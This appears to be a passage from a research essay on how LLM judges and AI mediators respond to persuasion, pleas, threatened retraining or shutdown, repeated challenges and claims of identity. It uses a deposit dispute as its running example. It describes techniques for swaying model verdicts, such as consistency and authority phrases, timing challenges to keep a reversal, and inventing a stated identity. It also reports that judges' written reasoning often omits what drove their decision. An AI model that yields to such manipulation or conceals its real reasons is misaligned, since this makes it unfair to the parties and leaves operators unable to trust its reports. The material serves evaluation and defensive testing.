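| Authority | Ethos | Claims that a maths expert checked the solution | 18 | 2.49% |
| Identity | Ethos | Claims that a logical model would naturally agree | 20 | 2.33% |

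Appeals to consistency distorted scores the most. They also produced the largest average increase on any one benchmark in these cases, which was 8% when GPT-3.5 Turbo graded a set of competition problems.

Pity was the least effective technique. Its average increase of 0.89% overstates its effect because it leaves out the 17 cases where the score fell. Across all 24 cases, pity lowered scores by about 1% on average. With the other ten judges, it raised scores more often, in 33 of 60 cases. Its average effect across all fourteen judges was close to zero.

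The results behind that average differed widely between model families. Pity raised the score in 21 of 24 cases with Meta's Llama models, but in only 10 of 36 with Qwen models and 9 of 24 with OpenAI models. The same plea might therefore help the tenant on one platform and hurt her on another, and she probably won't know which model she is writing to.

The pity sentences also differ from the tenant's message in that all five admit the solution may have flaws. A judge looking for mistakes could take that as a hint, which might explain why the scores often fell. The tenant writes that losing the money will ruin her, but she admits nothing about the carpet. The Reciprocity sentences, like the pity sentences, draw attention to the writer's effort, but they concede no fault, and they raised the score in 23 of 24 cases. An appeal that admits no weakness may therefore work better than the pity results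 suggest.

Hwang and colleagues also had Qwen 2.5 14B choose between two solutions to each of 100 problems, which is closer to a dispute because one side's gain is the other's loss. Without persuasion, solution A won 36% of the time and solution B 41%, with the rest tied. Adding a sentence to A that used the Consistency technique raised A's share to 42%. Adding an appeal to pity instead barely changed A's share (35.5%) and raised B's to 45%, so if anything it helped B. With 100 problems, differences this small could be chance.

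Combining techniques had a larger effect. Consistency and Identity together raised Qwen 2.5 14B's scores by 5.8 to 10.6%, depending on the benchmark. None of the ten strongest pairs included Pity.

Larger models were not reliably harder to persuade. Across all the techniques, Llama 3.1 70B raised its scores more often than the 8B version, and GPT-4o more often than GPT-4o mini. The smallest Llama model was the most erratic, with one Authority result 53% higher than its original score. These are older models, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones, but the results give little reason to assume that larger models resist persuasion better.

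In a test with Qwen 2.5 14B, telling the judge to ignore persuasion reduced the effect of Consistency and Pity but not of Identity or Reciprocity. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning tended to make the bias worse, because the explanation often repeated the persuasive phrase. This could matter for mediators because they often explain their proposals.

If these percentages carried over to a £400 settlement, which is a big assumption, Consistency would be worth about £14 and pity at most about £4. A letting agent with many past cases is best placed to use Consistency, because the agent can write that the mediator has accepted similar invoices before, while a first-time tenant has no past cases to cite. The agent's claim may be true, but a mediator with no memory of those cases can't check it.

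A judge that can check the evidence can still be swayed by false authority. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two copies of a judge used software tools to check a database transfer, and both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. The copy that had also received a false expert assessment scored the work 0.70 instead of 0.99 and failed it. A mediator that has the check-out report might still give too much weight to a party's claim about what a surveyor thinks.

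### "This decision will ruin me"

None of Hwang and colleagues' sentences describes what a bad result would do to the writer. The closest test concerns what AI models, rather than people, stand to lose. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three models (Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1) judge whether 1,520 AI-written responses were safe or unsafe. The responses ranged from clearly safe to openly harmful, and included some refusals and borderline answers.

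Each judge assessed the responses without any information about consequences, and again with each of three notes. The first note warned that developers would retrain models with low scores. The second warned of permanent shutdown, and the third promised that models with high scores would reach millions of users. The researchers measured the verdict shift,

ΔV = 100 × (share judged unsafe with the note − share judged unsafe without it),

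so a negative number means that the judge became more lenient. For example, the DeepSeek-R1 judge called 33.1% of the borderline responses in one benchmark unsafe without a note and 23.3% with the promise of wide release. That is a shift of −9.8 percentage points, the largest that Gupta and colleagues highlight.

They report average shifts of −2.2 to −3.5 points, depending on the judge and the note, but their detailed results for the same two safety benchmarks give smaller averages, from −0.3 to −2.6 points. The typical effect is small, though its direction is fairly consistent. Of the 72 combinations of judge, note, benchmark and response type, 46 moved towards leniency, 16 moved towards strictness, and 10 stayed the same.

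The leniency may not come from mercy, either. Gupta and colleagues expected the third note to make judges stricter, since a mistake would reach millions of people, but it also made them more lenient. They suggest that any mention of high stakes triggers a habit of avoiding conflict, which the models may have learned in post-training. The comparison also had no note of similar length that left out the stakes, so the extra text itself might have had an effect. The result therefore doesn't show that a judge weighs the suffering of the one it is judging.

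The test differs from the deposit dispute in two other ways. First, the researchers put the notes in the system prompt, the standing instructions that normally come from the operator. A model has more reason to trust that text than a tenant's message. A mediation company could come closer to repeating the experiment than the tenant could, by writing "tenants who lose their deposits may become homeless" in the system prompt. Second, the test had no opposing party. In the deposit dispute, the landlord could answer the tenant's plea with one of his own, and the two might cancel out.

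The leniency was strongest for borderline responses, where the judge had the most room to decide either way. If the same holds for mediators, a plea about consequences would have little effect when both parties accept a clear invoice, and more when they disagree about what is fair for a half-worn carpet.

A model's written reasoning may look neutral even when a note has changed its verdict, so an operator who reads it could miss the problem. Gupta and colleagues searched the DeepSeek-R1 judge's reasoning in all 4,560 judgments made with a note and found no mention of retraining, shutdown or release, though a keyword search can miss indirect references. Comparing verdicts with and without the note is a better check.

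### Why a reversal is not always a win

Both parties will usually respond to a mediator's first proposal, so the tenant may get more than one chance to change it. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini would change their verdicts when asked again. Each model chose the better response in each of 100 pairs. Repeating the question changed 2 of the 200 verdicts, and a neutral request to reconsider changed none.

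The researchers then challenged each verdict with a message in favour of the losing response. The messages expressed doubt, claimed that experts disagreed, or offered reasons. The models reversed 49% of their verdicts overall, and 74% when the message cited experts. Of the reversals that the researchers could compare with human preferences, 64% moved away from those preferences. The models were only slightly more likely to reverse a wrong verdict (54%) than a right one (45%), so the challenges were a poor way to correct mistakes.

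In a second test, the researchers chose which response to support without regard to the verdict, so about half the messages argued for the response that had already won. This time 19.4% of verdicts changed. To find out whether the messages steered the models, Dutta and Moharir calculated

net steering = P(verdict favours the named response after the challenge) − P(verdict favours it after a neutral request).

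The two probabilities were 49.4% and 51.3%, so net steering was about −2 points. The messages changed many verdicts, but on balance they did not move verdicts towards the response the messages supported.

For example, suppose a model has decided 200 tenancy disputes. Someone then argues for the loser in 100 of them and for the winner in the other 100, and 20 verdicts flip in each group. The model is unstable because it changed 40 verdicts. But 20 moved towards the side the message supported and 20 moved away from it, so someone couldn't help tenants win by always arguing for them.

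An unstable verdict is exploitable only if a party can move it in her own favour. Choosing when to challenge it can help her do that. A tenant who has just lost has nothing to lose by challenging the verdict, and she can stop once it is reversed. If each challenge had an independent 20% chance of reversing the verdict, three attempts would give her a 1 − 0.8³ = 49% chance of at least one reversal. She could then keep the new verdict, provided that the landlord didn't start challenging it too. Instability of this kind favours the party with more time and persistence.

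Dutta and Moharir's results suggest that when someone repeatedly challenges a model's verdict, the outcome depends on when they stop. After a first message expressing doubt, 10.2% of verdicts differed from the original. The share rose to 39.0% after a claim about experts, but fell to 18.6% after a message with reasons. Of 59 verdicts, 27 changed at least once, and many of those changed back.

The 49% figure also seems to depend a lot on the details of the test, since the rates in the second test imply that messages supporting the losing response succeeded only about 18% of the time. None of the messages expressed distress, and both models are from an older generation. The experiment shows that a message can reverse a model's verdict, but it does not show that an emotional plea would do so.

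A mediator must be able to reconsider, because a party may have found a receipt. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) identifies the same tension in legal decision tools, which should respond to good arguments without becoming impressionable. Dutta and Moharir suggest, as one remedy, making the model identify a substantive error before it changes its verdict. In the deposit dispute, the mediator could move from £400 only if it named the fact it had missed or misread, and it could let the other party answer first. Since the models often gave largely new justifications after a reversal, the platform should check that the named error is real.

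### Moral claims that a model already agrees with

The tenant might write that landlords shouldn't profit from people who are struggling, and the landlord might reply that people should pay for what they break. A model may rate one of these moral appeals as the better argument because it matches the model's existing leanings.

In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate only the persuasiveness of 27,756 arguments on matters of opinion, harmful claims and misinformation. They varied which side each argument took. A bare assertion that matched a model's trained beliefs scored higher than a well-made argument for the other side. In 88% of the failures the researchers analysed, the model inflated its rating because it agreed with the claim, often after identifying the argument as weak.

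The bias also appeared when models marked essays and judged debates. According to Zahraei and colleagues, it grew most during direct preference optimisation, a form of post-training that uses pairs of preferred and rejected replies. A model that learns which opinions people like to read may also learn to overrate arguments for those opinions. Some of this bias is reasonable when a claim is misinformation, because a mediator should give more weight to true claims. But a model that can't separate an argument's quality from its own agreement with it will struggle to restate both sides fairly.

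It's hard to predict who would benefit in the deposit dispute. Most people believe both that the strong shouldn't exploit the weak and that people should pay for damage, and most models presumably apply both principles. The advantage would go to whoever makes the dispute sound like a case of the principle to which the model gives more weight. Instead of offering evidence, the tenant might describe a £200 cleaning claim as exploitation, and the landlord might describe himself as a pensioner who depends on the rent.

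The effect is easier to predict when one party holds an unpopular view. Suppose two neighbours share the cost of a hedge, and one refuses to pay because he believes the contractor's spray is part of a government plot. If the contractor also failed to cut half the hedge, the neighbour has a good claim, but a biased mediator might dismiss it along with his theory. He would do better to leave the theory out, but people in disputes often write down what they think.

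### Who gains when a model prefers inaction

Models may also favour one kind of outcome before either party makes an appeal. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, compared several models with 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. In dilemmas between self-interest and the common good, the models were more altruistic than the people. In moral dilemmas, they showed a stronger omission bias than the people did, meaning they usually preferred doing nothing to acting. A second study, with 490 participants, found the same bias. It also found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas, even when the question was reworded so that "no" meant the opposite choice.

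In a dispute, doing nothing usually helps whoever is content with how things stand. A dismissed worker who pleads for her job back is asking for action, so a bias towards inaction would favour her employer, however moving her message is. If she still has the job and pleads to keep it, the same bias would help her.

The deposit is a less obvious case. If the landlord holds the money, inaction leaves him with it. If the scheme holds it, inaction helps neither of them, though delay hurts the tenant more if she needs the money by Friday. But the mediator might treat the deduction as the action, and so favour returning the full deposit. The tenant encourages that view if she says "Please don't take this money from me", whereas "please make him give it back" presents the same outcome as something the mediator has to do.

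The tendency to answer "no" would also make the wording of the mediator's question important. Answering "no" to "Should the landlord keep the disputed £400?" favours the tenant, while answering "no" to "Should the tenant get the disputed £400 back?" favours the landlord. A party could therefore gain by persuading the mediator to use her wording, without expressing any distress.

The models' altruism could also affect the dispute. If only the tenant made a moral appeal, the mediator might encourage only the landlord to be generous. Cheung and colleagues tested dilemmas, not negotiations, so this still needs to be checked.

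Results from moral dilemmas can also depend on trivial features of the prompt. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers, and concluded that earlier claims about models' moral judgments did not hold up. A tester checking whether the tenant's appeal influenced the mediator should therefore run the dispute with the labels swapped and with the question put both ways, since a £40 difference might otherwise come from calling her "Party B".

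## Simulated judgments where the rules leave discretion

Some decisions follow a fixed rule, such as a lender's minimum credit score, and sympathy can't change the result if the model applies the rule correctly. Other decisions are discretionary, meaning that the rules leave room for judgment and more than one answer is defensible. A deposit scheme's standard of what is fair and reasonable is partly discretionary, so the tenant's panic attacks might count for more there. Researchers have looked for such an effect in human judges and, since 2025, have given some of the same cases to language models.

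### Sympathy in human judges

*Heart Versus Head* (Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie, 2015) suggests that judges can't fully set aside their feelings about litigants, although judges usually say those feelings play no part in their rulings. The researchers gave judges short written cases at eighteen judicial training sessions between 2008 and 2013, without telling them what the research was about. The cases covered subjects such as illegal immigration, credit card debt and a strip search, and about 500 judges received the immigration case.

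Their explanation is that people who want a particular result still look for reasons that would satisfy a neutral observer, and give up if they can't find any. Discretion matters because an unclear rule leaves many more such reasons than a clear one. Wistrich and colleagues describe an experiment in which Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon asked participants, who were not judges, whether a post on an internet bulletin board was more like a newspaper article, which can be libellous, or a telephone call. Participants tended to choose whichever comparison let a likeable plaintiff win or made an odious one lose. They then applied the same comparison to an unrelated case.

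The same thing could happen with the burnt carpet. Suppose it cost £400 and is five years old. If it should last ten years, it has half its value left, and the tenant owes £200. If it should last only eight, it has three-eighths left, and she owes £150. Both lifespans are defensible, so a mediator could choose eight years out of sympathy and sincerely believe that the choice was based on the evidence.

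In *Why Choose?*, a published reply, Maroney accepts that liking or disliking a litigant can sway a legal ruling. But she calls the choice between heart and head a false one, and says these experiments don't address the broader influence of judges' emotions.

A more realistic experiment found a large effect. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) had US federal judges spend 55 minutes on an appeal adapted from a case at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The defendant was an army chief who had supplied a separate force that committed war crimes. The appeal depended on whether aiding a crime requires help "specifically directed" at it. They varied the defendant's identity and a weak precedent on that question.

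The experiment's *Online Appendix* (2026) describes how the two men differed. One was a Serb who, after retiring, chaired the United Serbia Party and advised the government on "Serb victims of Albanian persecution". The other was a Croat who became vice-chairman of a reconciliation commission. Only the Croat's brief included a paragraph expressing his "deep regret at all bloodshed" and denying responsibility. That paragraph is close to an appeal because it adds nothing on the legal question.

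The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges upheld the two men's convictions differed by 45%. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and policy but never mentioned the defendant's character. With only about sixteen judges per defendant, the size of the defendant's effect is uncertain. The two men also differed in nationality, later career and regret all at once, so regret may have contributed a lot or nothing.

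Sympathy doesn't always have this effect on judges. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car-accident case and found no evidence that sympathy mattered and only weak evidence that the law did. They also reported, in the paper's 2021 version, that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap. Judges can therefore depart from the law without favouring the more sympathetic party.

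### GPT-4o and GPT-5 as judges

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o the war-crimes appeal from Spamann and Klöhn's experiment with judges. The precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but the defendant's sympathetic portrayal did not. The judges had shown the opposite pattern, while law students in the same experiment had shown a pattern similar to GPT-4o's. Posner and Saran count 31 judges in the original experiment, although Spamann and Klöhn report 32.

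Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a blog post that Claude drafted from their paper and they lightly edited, describes how they asked the model to predict how a panel of judges would rule and told it to consider sympathy. GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but then dismissed them as legally irrelevant. The January 2025 version of the paper reports "little success" with such prompts, and the revised version reports "no success".

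Their second study, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), gave GPT-5 the car-accident case, in which a driver gives a friend a lift, the friend is injured, and the court must decide which jurisdiction's law applies. A rule might select the law of the place where the accident happened, while a standard might require the court to decide which place has the closest connection to the dispute, which takes more judgment. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, Posner and Saran varied the place of the accident, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether a rule or a standard applied. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time.

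If GPT-5 ruled correctly in every version, sympathy can't have changed its rulings. But the standard left less discretion than it might seem, because Posner and Saran could still mark answers right or wrong, which nobody can do with a £360 settlement. The human judges had also shown no sympathy effect in this case, so it may be a weak test of whether sympathy affects a model's rulings.

A model's instructions may matter more than how much discretion the law leaves. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. Across six experiments and about 50,000 decisions, the humans balanced the legal rule against what seemed just in the particular case. The models mostly applied whichever one they were told to, largely ignoring justice when told to follow the law and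 disregarding the law when told to do justice. Telling them to consider sympathy for the litigants made them somewhat less rigid, but still far more rigid than people.

This result is a partial exception to Posner and Saran's failure to make GPT-4o respond to sympathy through prompts, and it suggests that prompts can sometimes have that effect. A mediation company that tells its model to find "a fair outcome for both sides" may be giving it something close to the justice instruction without realising it.

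Models also differ in their judgments. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* asked five models whether someone should break a contract to take a more profitable offer if the other side could receive full compensation. GPT-5 recommended breaking it 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. The study didn't test sympathy, but it shows that predicting one model's judgments from another's is unsafe.

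### Whether indifference is a virtue

Posner and Saran doubt that GPT-4o's indifference to sympathy makes it a good judge. They reason that GPT-4o must be a worse judge than the professionals unless law students are better than the professionals too. Norton, a US bankruptcy judge, quotes this passage with amusement. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that Posner asked in a 2026 lecture, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Posner and Saran argue that the judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because judges can depart from a rule that would produce a bad outcome.

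This argument supports discretion better than it supports sympathy. A judge who thinks a rule is too harsh can soften it for everyone in the same position. In the war-crimes case, however, both generals had given the same kind of help and faced the same rule, and one was merely easier to like. Letting him off while convicting the other doesn't correct the rule, and it creates the problem Wistrich and colleagues warn against, one law for sympathetic people and another for the rest.

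Even so, a mediator that ignored everything without legal significance would miss useful trades, such as the landlord keeping a little more in return for paying the tenant by Friday. An appeal court has no reason to look for such trades, so the legal experiments can't show whether a model would find them.

### Rating victims and setting damages

Models look much less indifferent when they rate someone's character. People tend to judge someone as more moral after another person has wronged them, which psychologists call the virtuous-victim effect. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) tested five models with a story about a student, Lucia, who lends her iPad to a classmate. The classmate returns it in one version and breaks it in the other, while Lucia behaves identically in both. The models rated Lucia's trustworthiness and moral character on nine-point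 scales, and Liu combined the two ratings.

| Model | iPad returned | iPad broken | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 8.2 | 8.7 | +0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.7 | 7.4 | +0.7 |
| ChatGPT 5 Instant | 7.9 | 8.8 | +0.9 |
| ChatGPT 5 Thinking | 6.5 | 7.9 | +1.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1 | 8.0 | +1.9 |

In an earlier experiment with people, the average rise was 0.5 points. DeepSeek's rise was the same, and the other four models' were larger. The comparison is rough, because Liu changed the story to stop the models from recognising it, and each score is an average of ten usable answers about one minor mishap. For a story about sexual assault, several models refused to give ratings, and ChatGPT 5 Instant gave the victim 9.0 in every version, so its score had no room to rise.

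A character rating could affect a dispute in which the mediator has to decide whom to believe, although rating a character is different from proposing a settlement and nobody in the story was asking for anything. Suppose the inventory doesn't mention a £200 stain, and the landlord blames the tenant while she says it was there when she moved in. If the mediator thinks each account is equally likely, it might suggest that she pay £100. If seeing her as a victim makes it 60% confident in her account, it would suggest £80 by the same reasoning. In the original deposit dispute, the documents establish who burnt the carpet, so her apparent trustworthiness should matter much less.

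Liu's employment-discrimination case is closer to a settlement because the models had to choose an amount of money. The versions differed only in the employer's prestige, yet the average award against the prestigious company was 1.6 to 3.1 times as high, depending on the model. In earlier research on human decisions, the ratio was about 3.

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest ratio, awarding an average of $74.5 million against the prestigious company and $24.3 million against the ordinary one. But one of its awards was $325 million. That award must have been against the prestigious company, because the ten awards against the ordinary one total only about $243 million. Without it, the average against the prestigious company falls to about $47 million, or 1.9 times the ordinary company's. The prestige effect remains, but much of Gemini's apparent difference from the other models comes from that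 one award.

Liu's result suggests that an irrelevant fact about a party can influence a sum that the rules leave open. It isn't an example of sympathy winning a party more money, though. The models may have treated a prestigious company as able to afford more, or as needing a larger penalty to notice.

### Dividing money among people in need

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) comes closer to the tenant's situation because the people asking for money describe their own hardship. Fourteen models read short requests for help with medical bills, rent or education. In the main task, they divided $10,000 among the applicants they were shown. To test the effect of explanations, Lukk gave the models five applicants at a time, each with a different account of how the trouble began.

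The applicants in one set of rent requests have all lost the use of a car and had to give up most of their shifts. They are two months behind on rent and fear eviction. One gives no reason for losing the car. Others blame a crash, an engine problem they had put off checking, or a crash after drink-driving. The last applicant also had a drink-driving crash but takes responsibility and has started counselling.

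On average, applicants who blamed circumstances received $469 more than those who had made a mistake, who in turn received $691 more than those with a stigmatised cause, such as drinking. Applicants with a stigmatised cause received an average of $795 more if their explanation included a step towards recovery, although that estimate is uncertain (95% confidence interval $355 to $1,234). These gaps between explanations were several times larger than those between applicants whose names suggested different races or genders.

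Lukk also tested whether naming a criterion changed the results. The ordinary instruction asked the models to allocate by "funding priority". One variant defined this as who would benefit most, and another as who was most deserving. The table gives the median gap across models for a smaller set of requests, so its first row is lower than the overall averages.

| Criterion in the instructions | Extra for blaming circumstances instead of a mistake | Extra for adding a recovery step to a stigmatised cause |
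|---|---|---|
| Funding priority only | $165 | $100 |
| Need (who would benefit most) | $280 | $433 |
| Merit (who is most deserving) | $381 | $467 |

With five applicants, an equal share is $2,000, so the first gap grew from about 8% of a share to 14% under need and 19% under merit. The rise under merit makes sense, since many people think someone who neglected an engine deserves less help. The rise under need is harder to explain, because two tenants facing the same eviction would seem to benefit equally from the rent money, whatever happened to their cars. The models apparently judged who would benefit most partly by who was to blame.

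A party could exploit this by changing the explanation instead of adding emotion. The tenant might write that she burnt the carpet while looking after a sick child, or that she forgot about a hot iron. She caused the damage and is equally liable either way, but the first explanation makes her look unlucky and the second makes her look careless. A promise to be more careful might also help, though the mediator would have no way to check it, as with the counselling in Lukk's requests.

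These explanations aren't purely emotional, because each adds a fact about the cause. That fact may reasonably matter when deciding whether to give charity. In a deposit dispute, it could matter if it suggested the landlord was responsible, for example that a faulty socket caused the burn. A mediator should therefore check whether each explanation changes who is responsible.

Stronger models weren't more resistant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 followed human ideas of deservingness most closely, and the small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite followed them least. The models had to answer with numbers alone, and Lukk turned off or limited their reasoning where possible, so they might have answered differently if allowed to reason more. The study also had no group of people divide the same money. Surveys suggest that people favour the same kinds of applicant, but not that they would give the same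 dollar amounts.

### What post-training adds

If models learn a caring manner in post-training, they may learn a preference for kind answers there as well. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models*, who are not the team behind EmotionPrompt, compared models' answers with those of real people on 406 survey questions. The models had to answer as people with particular backgrounds. The researchers ordered each question's options from least to most benevolent and calculated

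bias = Σ (i/N) × (Fᵢ − Gᵢ),

where N is the number of options, Fᵢ is the share of the model's answers that chose option i, and Gᵢ is the share of people who did. Moving 10% of the answers up one step on a four-option question raises the score by 0.10 × 1/4 = 0.025. The average bias was 0.027, so the typical shift was about that small.

It was larger for harm aversion (0.066) and for giving socially approved answers (0.059). The average for emotional softening, the category that sounds closest to what the tenant hopes for, was almost zero (0.001). The text describes 18 models, but the detailed results list 23, of which ten scored above the human baseline on emotional softening and thirteen below it.

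To look for the cause of the bias, Li and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 base models, which had only been pretrained, with their instruction-tuned versions. Average bias rose after tuning in four of the five sizes, most in the 32-billion-parameter model, and fell slightly in the 3-billion-parameter model. This is fairly direct evidence that post-training contributes to the bias, because the two versions share the same pretraining.

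The evidence comes from only one family of models, though. Tuning also teaches a model to answer multiple-choice questions more reliably, which might account for some of the change. Developers combine several methods in post-training, so the comparison doesn't show which one caused the change.

Another test suggests that some of this benevolence is hard to remove. When the researchers described the people as selfish and tolerant of harm, three models still stayed at or above the human baseline on harm aversion, helping others and social approval. Letting a model reason before answering reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

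The survey questions had no opposing sides, so they can't show whether post-training makes a mediator favour the distressed party. Harm aversion could make a mediator reluctant to take money from the tenant, but also reluctant to leave the landlord with an unpaid bill. A general preference for kindness becomes outcome favour only if the mediator extends it more to one side.

Li and colleagues' remedy has the same limitation. They ask each question twice, once with a description of the person and once with a neutral description, and adjust the probability of each answer a:

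P*(a) ∝ P(a | person) / P(a | neutral)^α.

For example, a model might choose the kinder of two answers 80% of the time for a particular person and 70% of the time for a neutral one. The adjusted probability of the kinder answer is about 72% at α = 0.5 and about 63% at α = 1. In their tests, an α near 0.5 brought the average answers close to those of real people.

A mediator's operator might try the same correction by comparing answers with and without the tenant's plea. If the plea took the place of the description in the formula, the correction would preserve the plea's effect, because the formula removes the kindness a model would show anyone and keeps whatever the description adds. The operator would also need a human baseline to choose α, and no survey of correct settlements exists to provide one.

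### Which task a mediator is doing

GPT-4o was tested in both kinds of experiment. It was unaffected by the general's regret, but in FairFund-Bench it followed human ideas of deservingness more closely than ten of the other thirteen models. Differences between models therefore can't fully explain the results, and the task also matters.

The question in a legal appeal is what the law requires. Posner argues that models learn the "official story" of law from judges' published reasons, and judges seldom admit to sympathy in those reasons. The judges in Spamann and Klöhn's study didn't mention the defendant's character in their reasons, even though it seems to have affected their decisions. A model trained on opinions like those would learn to discuss precedent and dismiss a defendant's regret. By contrast, people writing about charity and character openly discuss who has suffered and who is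 to blame.

Experiments that end in a verdict are also less able to detect a small effect than those in which the model sets an amount of money. A verdict is either guilty or not guilty, so it would stay the same if the general's regret weakened a model's preference for conviction without reversing it. A model dividing $10,000 can move $50 from one applicant to another, and a settlement in pounds is just as sensitive.

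Discretion alone is therefore not enough to make a model respond to sympathy. In the war-crimes appeal, the judges used their discretion to act on sympathy, but GPT-4o, with the same discretion, did not. A model seems more likely to respond to sympathy when it must decide what someone deserves, or when it is told to seek justice instead of applying the law.

Mediation involves both kinds of question. Estimating what an adjudicator would award the landlord is like deciding the legal appeal, and the tenant's panic attacks may have little effect on it. Proposing a split that "feels fair to both" is much more like dividing aid. In deposit disputes, documents and a fallback decision help keep the mediator focused on the legal question. Parents dividing the school holidays, or neighbours arguing about noise, often have neither. Overall, mediation probably resembles the aid budget more than the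 appeal, because mediators work with needs and interests that a court would ignore. The comparison is limited, though, because the aid applicants couldn't answer one another and didn't have to pay for another applicant's misfortune with their own money.

The operator can keep the two questions apart by having the model first estimate the adjudicator's award from the evidence alone, and then suggest a settlement. If the estimate is £400 and the suggestion is £360, the model would have to give a reason for the £40 difference, and both parties could challenge that reason.

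Asking for a prediction doesn't remove sympathy completely. In Katz and Zamir's experiments, models that predicted judges' decisions were slightly less rigid than models that made the decisions themselves. In the benevolence study, models that predicted a person's answer showed less kindness than models that answered directly. Both changes brought the models closer to human behaviour, though from opposite directions. If deposit adjudicators tend to favour distressed tenants, an accurate prediction would include that tendency.

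## Claims of protected identity and group membership

The tenant might write, "As a disabled veteran, I can't afford to lose this money." That statement isn't evidence about the carpet. A tester can use an identity swap, which changes only the group a party belongs to, to find out whether the statement changes the terms.

Researchers either state the group ("I'm an immigrant") or imply it through a clue such as a name, a dialect or a university. A party can invent a stated identity in one sentence. A false name is harder to keep up if a document such as a tenancy agreement shows the real one, and few people could write in an unfamiliar dialect for a whole mediation. Tests of stated identity are therefore better evidence of whether a party could exploit a mediator, while tests of implied identity mostly show whether a model treats people differently when nobody is trying to use their identity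 to gain an advantage.

How someone signals membership in a group can also change the effect. *Stereotype or Personalization?* (2024) compared chatbot recommendations when users stated their race, implied it or revealed nothing. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, cite it as finding no significant difference between recommendations for users of African American English and of standard American English. They also cite research in which models sentenced defendants more severely if their tweets were in African American English. When a prompt states that someone is Black, models have often favored that person instead.

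### A model that favoured protected groups

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) asked Claude 2.0, an early Anthropic model, to make 70 kinds of yes/no decisions, such as whether to approve a rental application, a refund or an insurance claim. A "yes" always favored the person concerned. They created 135 versions of each decision, one for every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, for a total of 9,450 questions.

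They measured bias with a discrimination score,

score = ln[p / (1 − p)] − ln[p₀ / (1 − p₀)],

where p is the model's probability of "yes" for a member of the group and p₀ is its probability for a white man of 60. If he has a 50% chance, a score of 1 gives the other person 73%.

Without correction, Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and every non-white group over the white man, and disfavoured people over 60. A landlord who stressed that he was 75 might have hurt his case. The racial effects were larger when the prompt stated the race, which is the easiest kind of claim to invent, than when it used a name. With names, the advantage for Black people was not statistically significant.

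Emotional wording tended to increase the bias, while a formal list of facts reduced it. But the emotional wording came from the person asking for the decision, who wrote things like "I really just want to make the right call here". This result makes it plausible that a distressed message would strengthen an identity claim, but the study did not test that directly.

Tamkin and colleagues suggest two possible causes, though they tested neither. The people who rated replies in post-training may have had different preferences from the average American voter, or the model may have overgeneralized from examples meant to counter racism and sexism.

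Simple instructions removed most of the bias, such as telling the model that considering protected characteristics was illegal or asking it to imagine a profile without them. Both lowered the average score to about 0.15, which would turn a 50% chance into 54%, and the decisions still correlated at about 0.92 with the original ones.

### Instructions that fail in realistic prompts

A mediation company may need to do more than tell its model to ignore identity. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models whether to interview job candidates, changed the signals of race and gender on otherwise identical résumés, and included one of four instructions against bias. The instructions kept the bias close to zero in short prompts but could fail once a prompt contained ordinary detail.

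The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than white ones. The gap for Mistral Small 24B, an open model, rose from 2 points to 11. Models also favoured women over men, usually by a smaller margin. Removing Meta's phrases about diversity made little difference.

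Asking the commercial models to reason before answering made the racial gap disappear, but the gap returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks also examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, and found that its reasoning never mentioned either one.

A subtler test added one line to anonymous résumés, listing membership of a university's alumni network. Models favoured candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. Such a membership is almost as easy to invent as a stated identity. It could also signal prestige or region, although a correction aimed at race reduced the effect.

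The correction works on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads. Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for prompts about each of two groups and used the difference to find a direction u associated with race or gender. They then changed each activation v to

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u,

where b is the midpoint between the two groups. If one group averages 2 along that direction and the other averages 6, every candidate moves to 4. This cut the gaps to below 2.5 points, at a cost of 0.1 to 3.7 points on a general knowledge test. A mediation company could do this with an open model, but not with one that it can only reach over the internet.

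A mediator's prompt probably resembles the realistic résumé prompts more than the short ones, because it contains platform rules, documents and an hour of messages. An instruction to be neutral may therefore work when a company tests it on three-line disputes but fail in real mediations.

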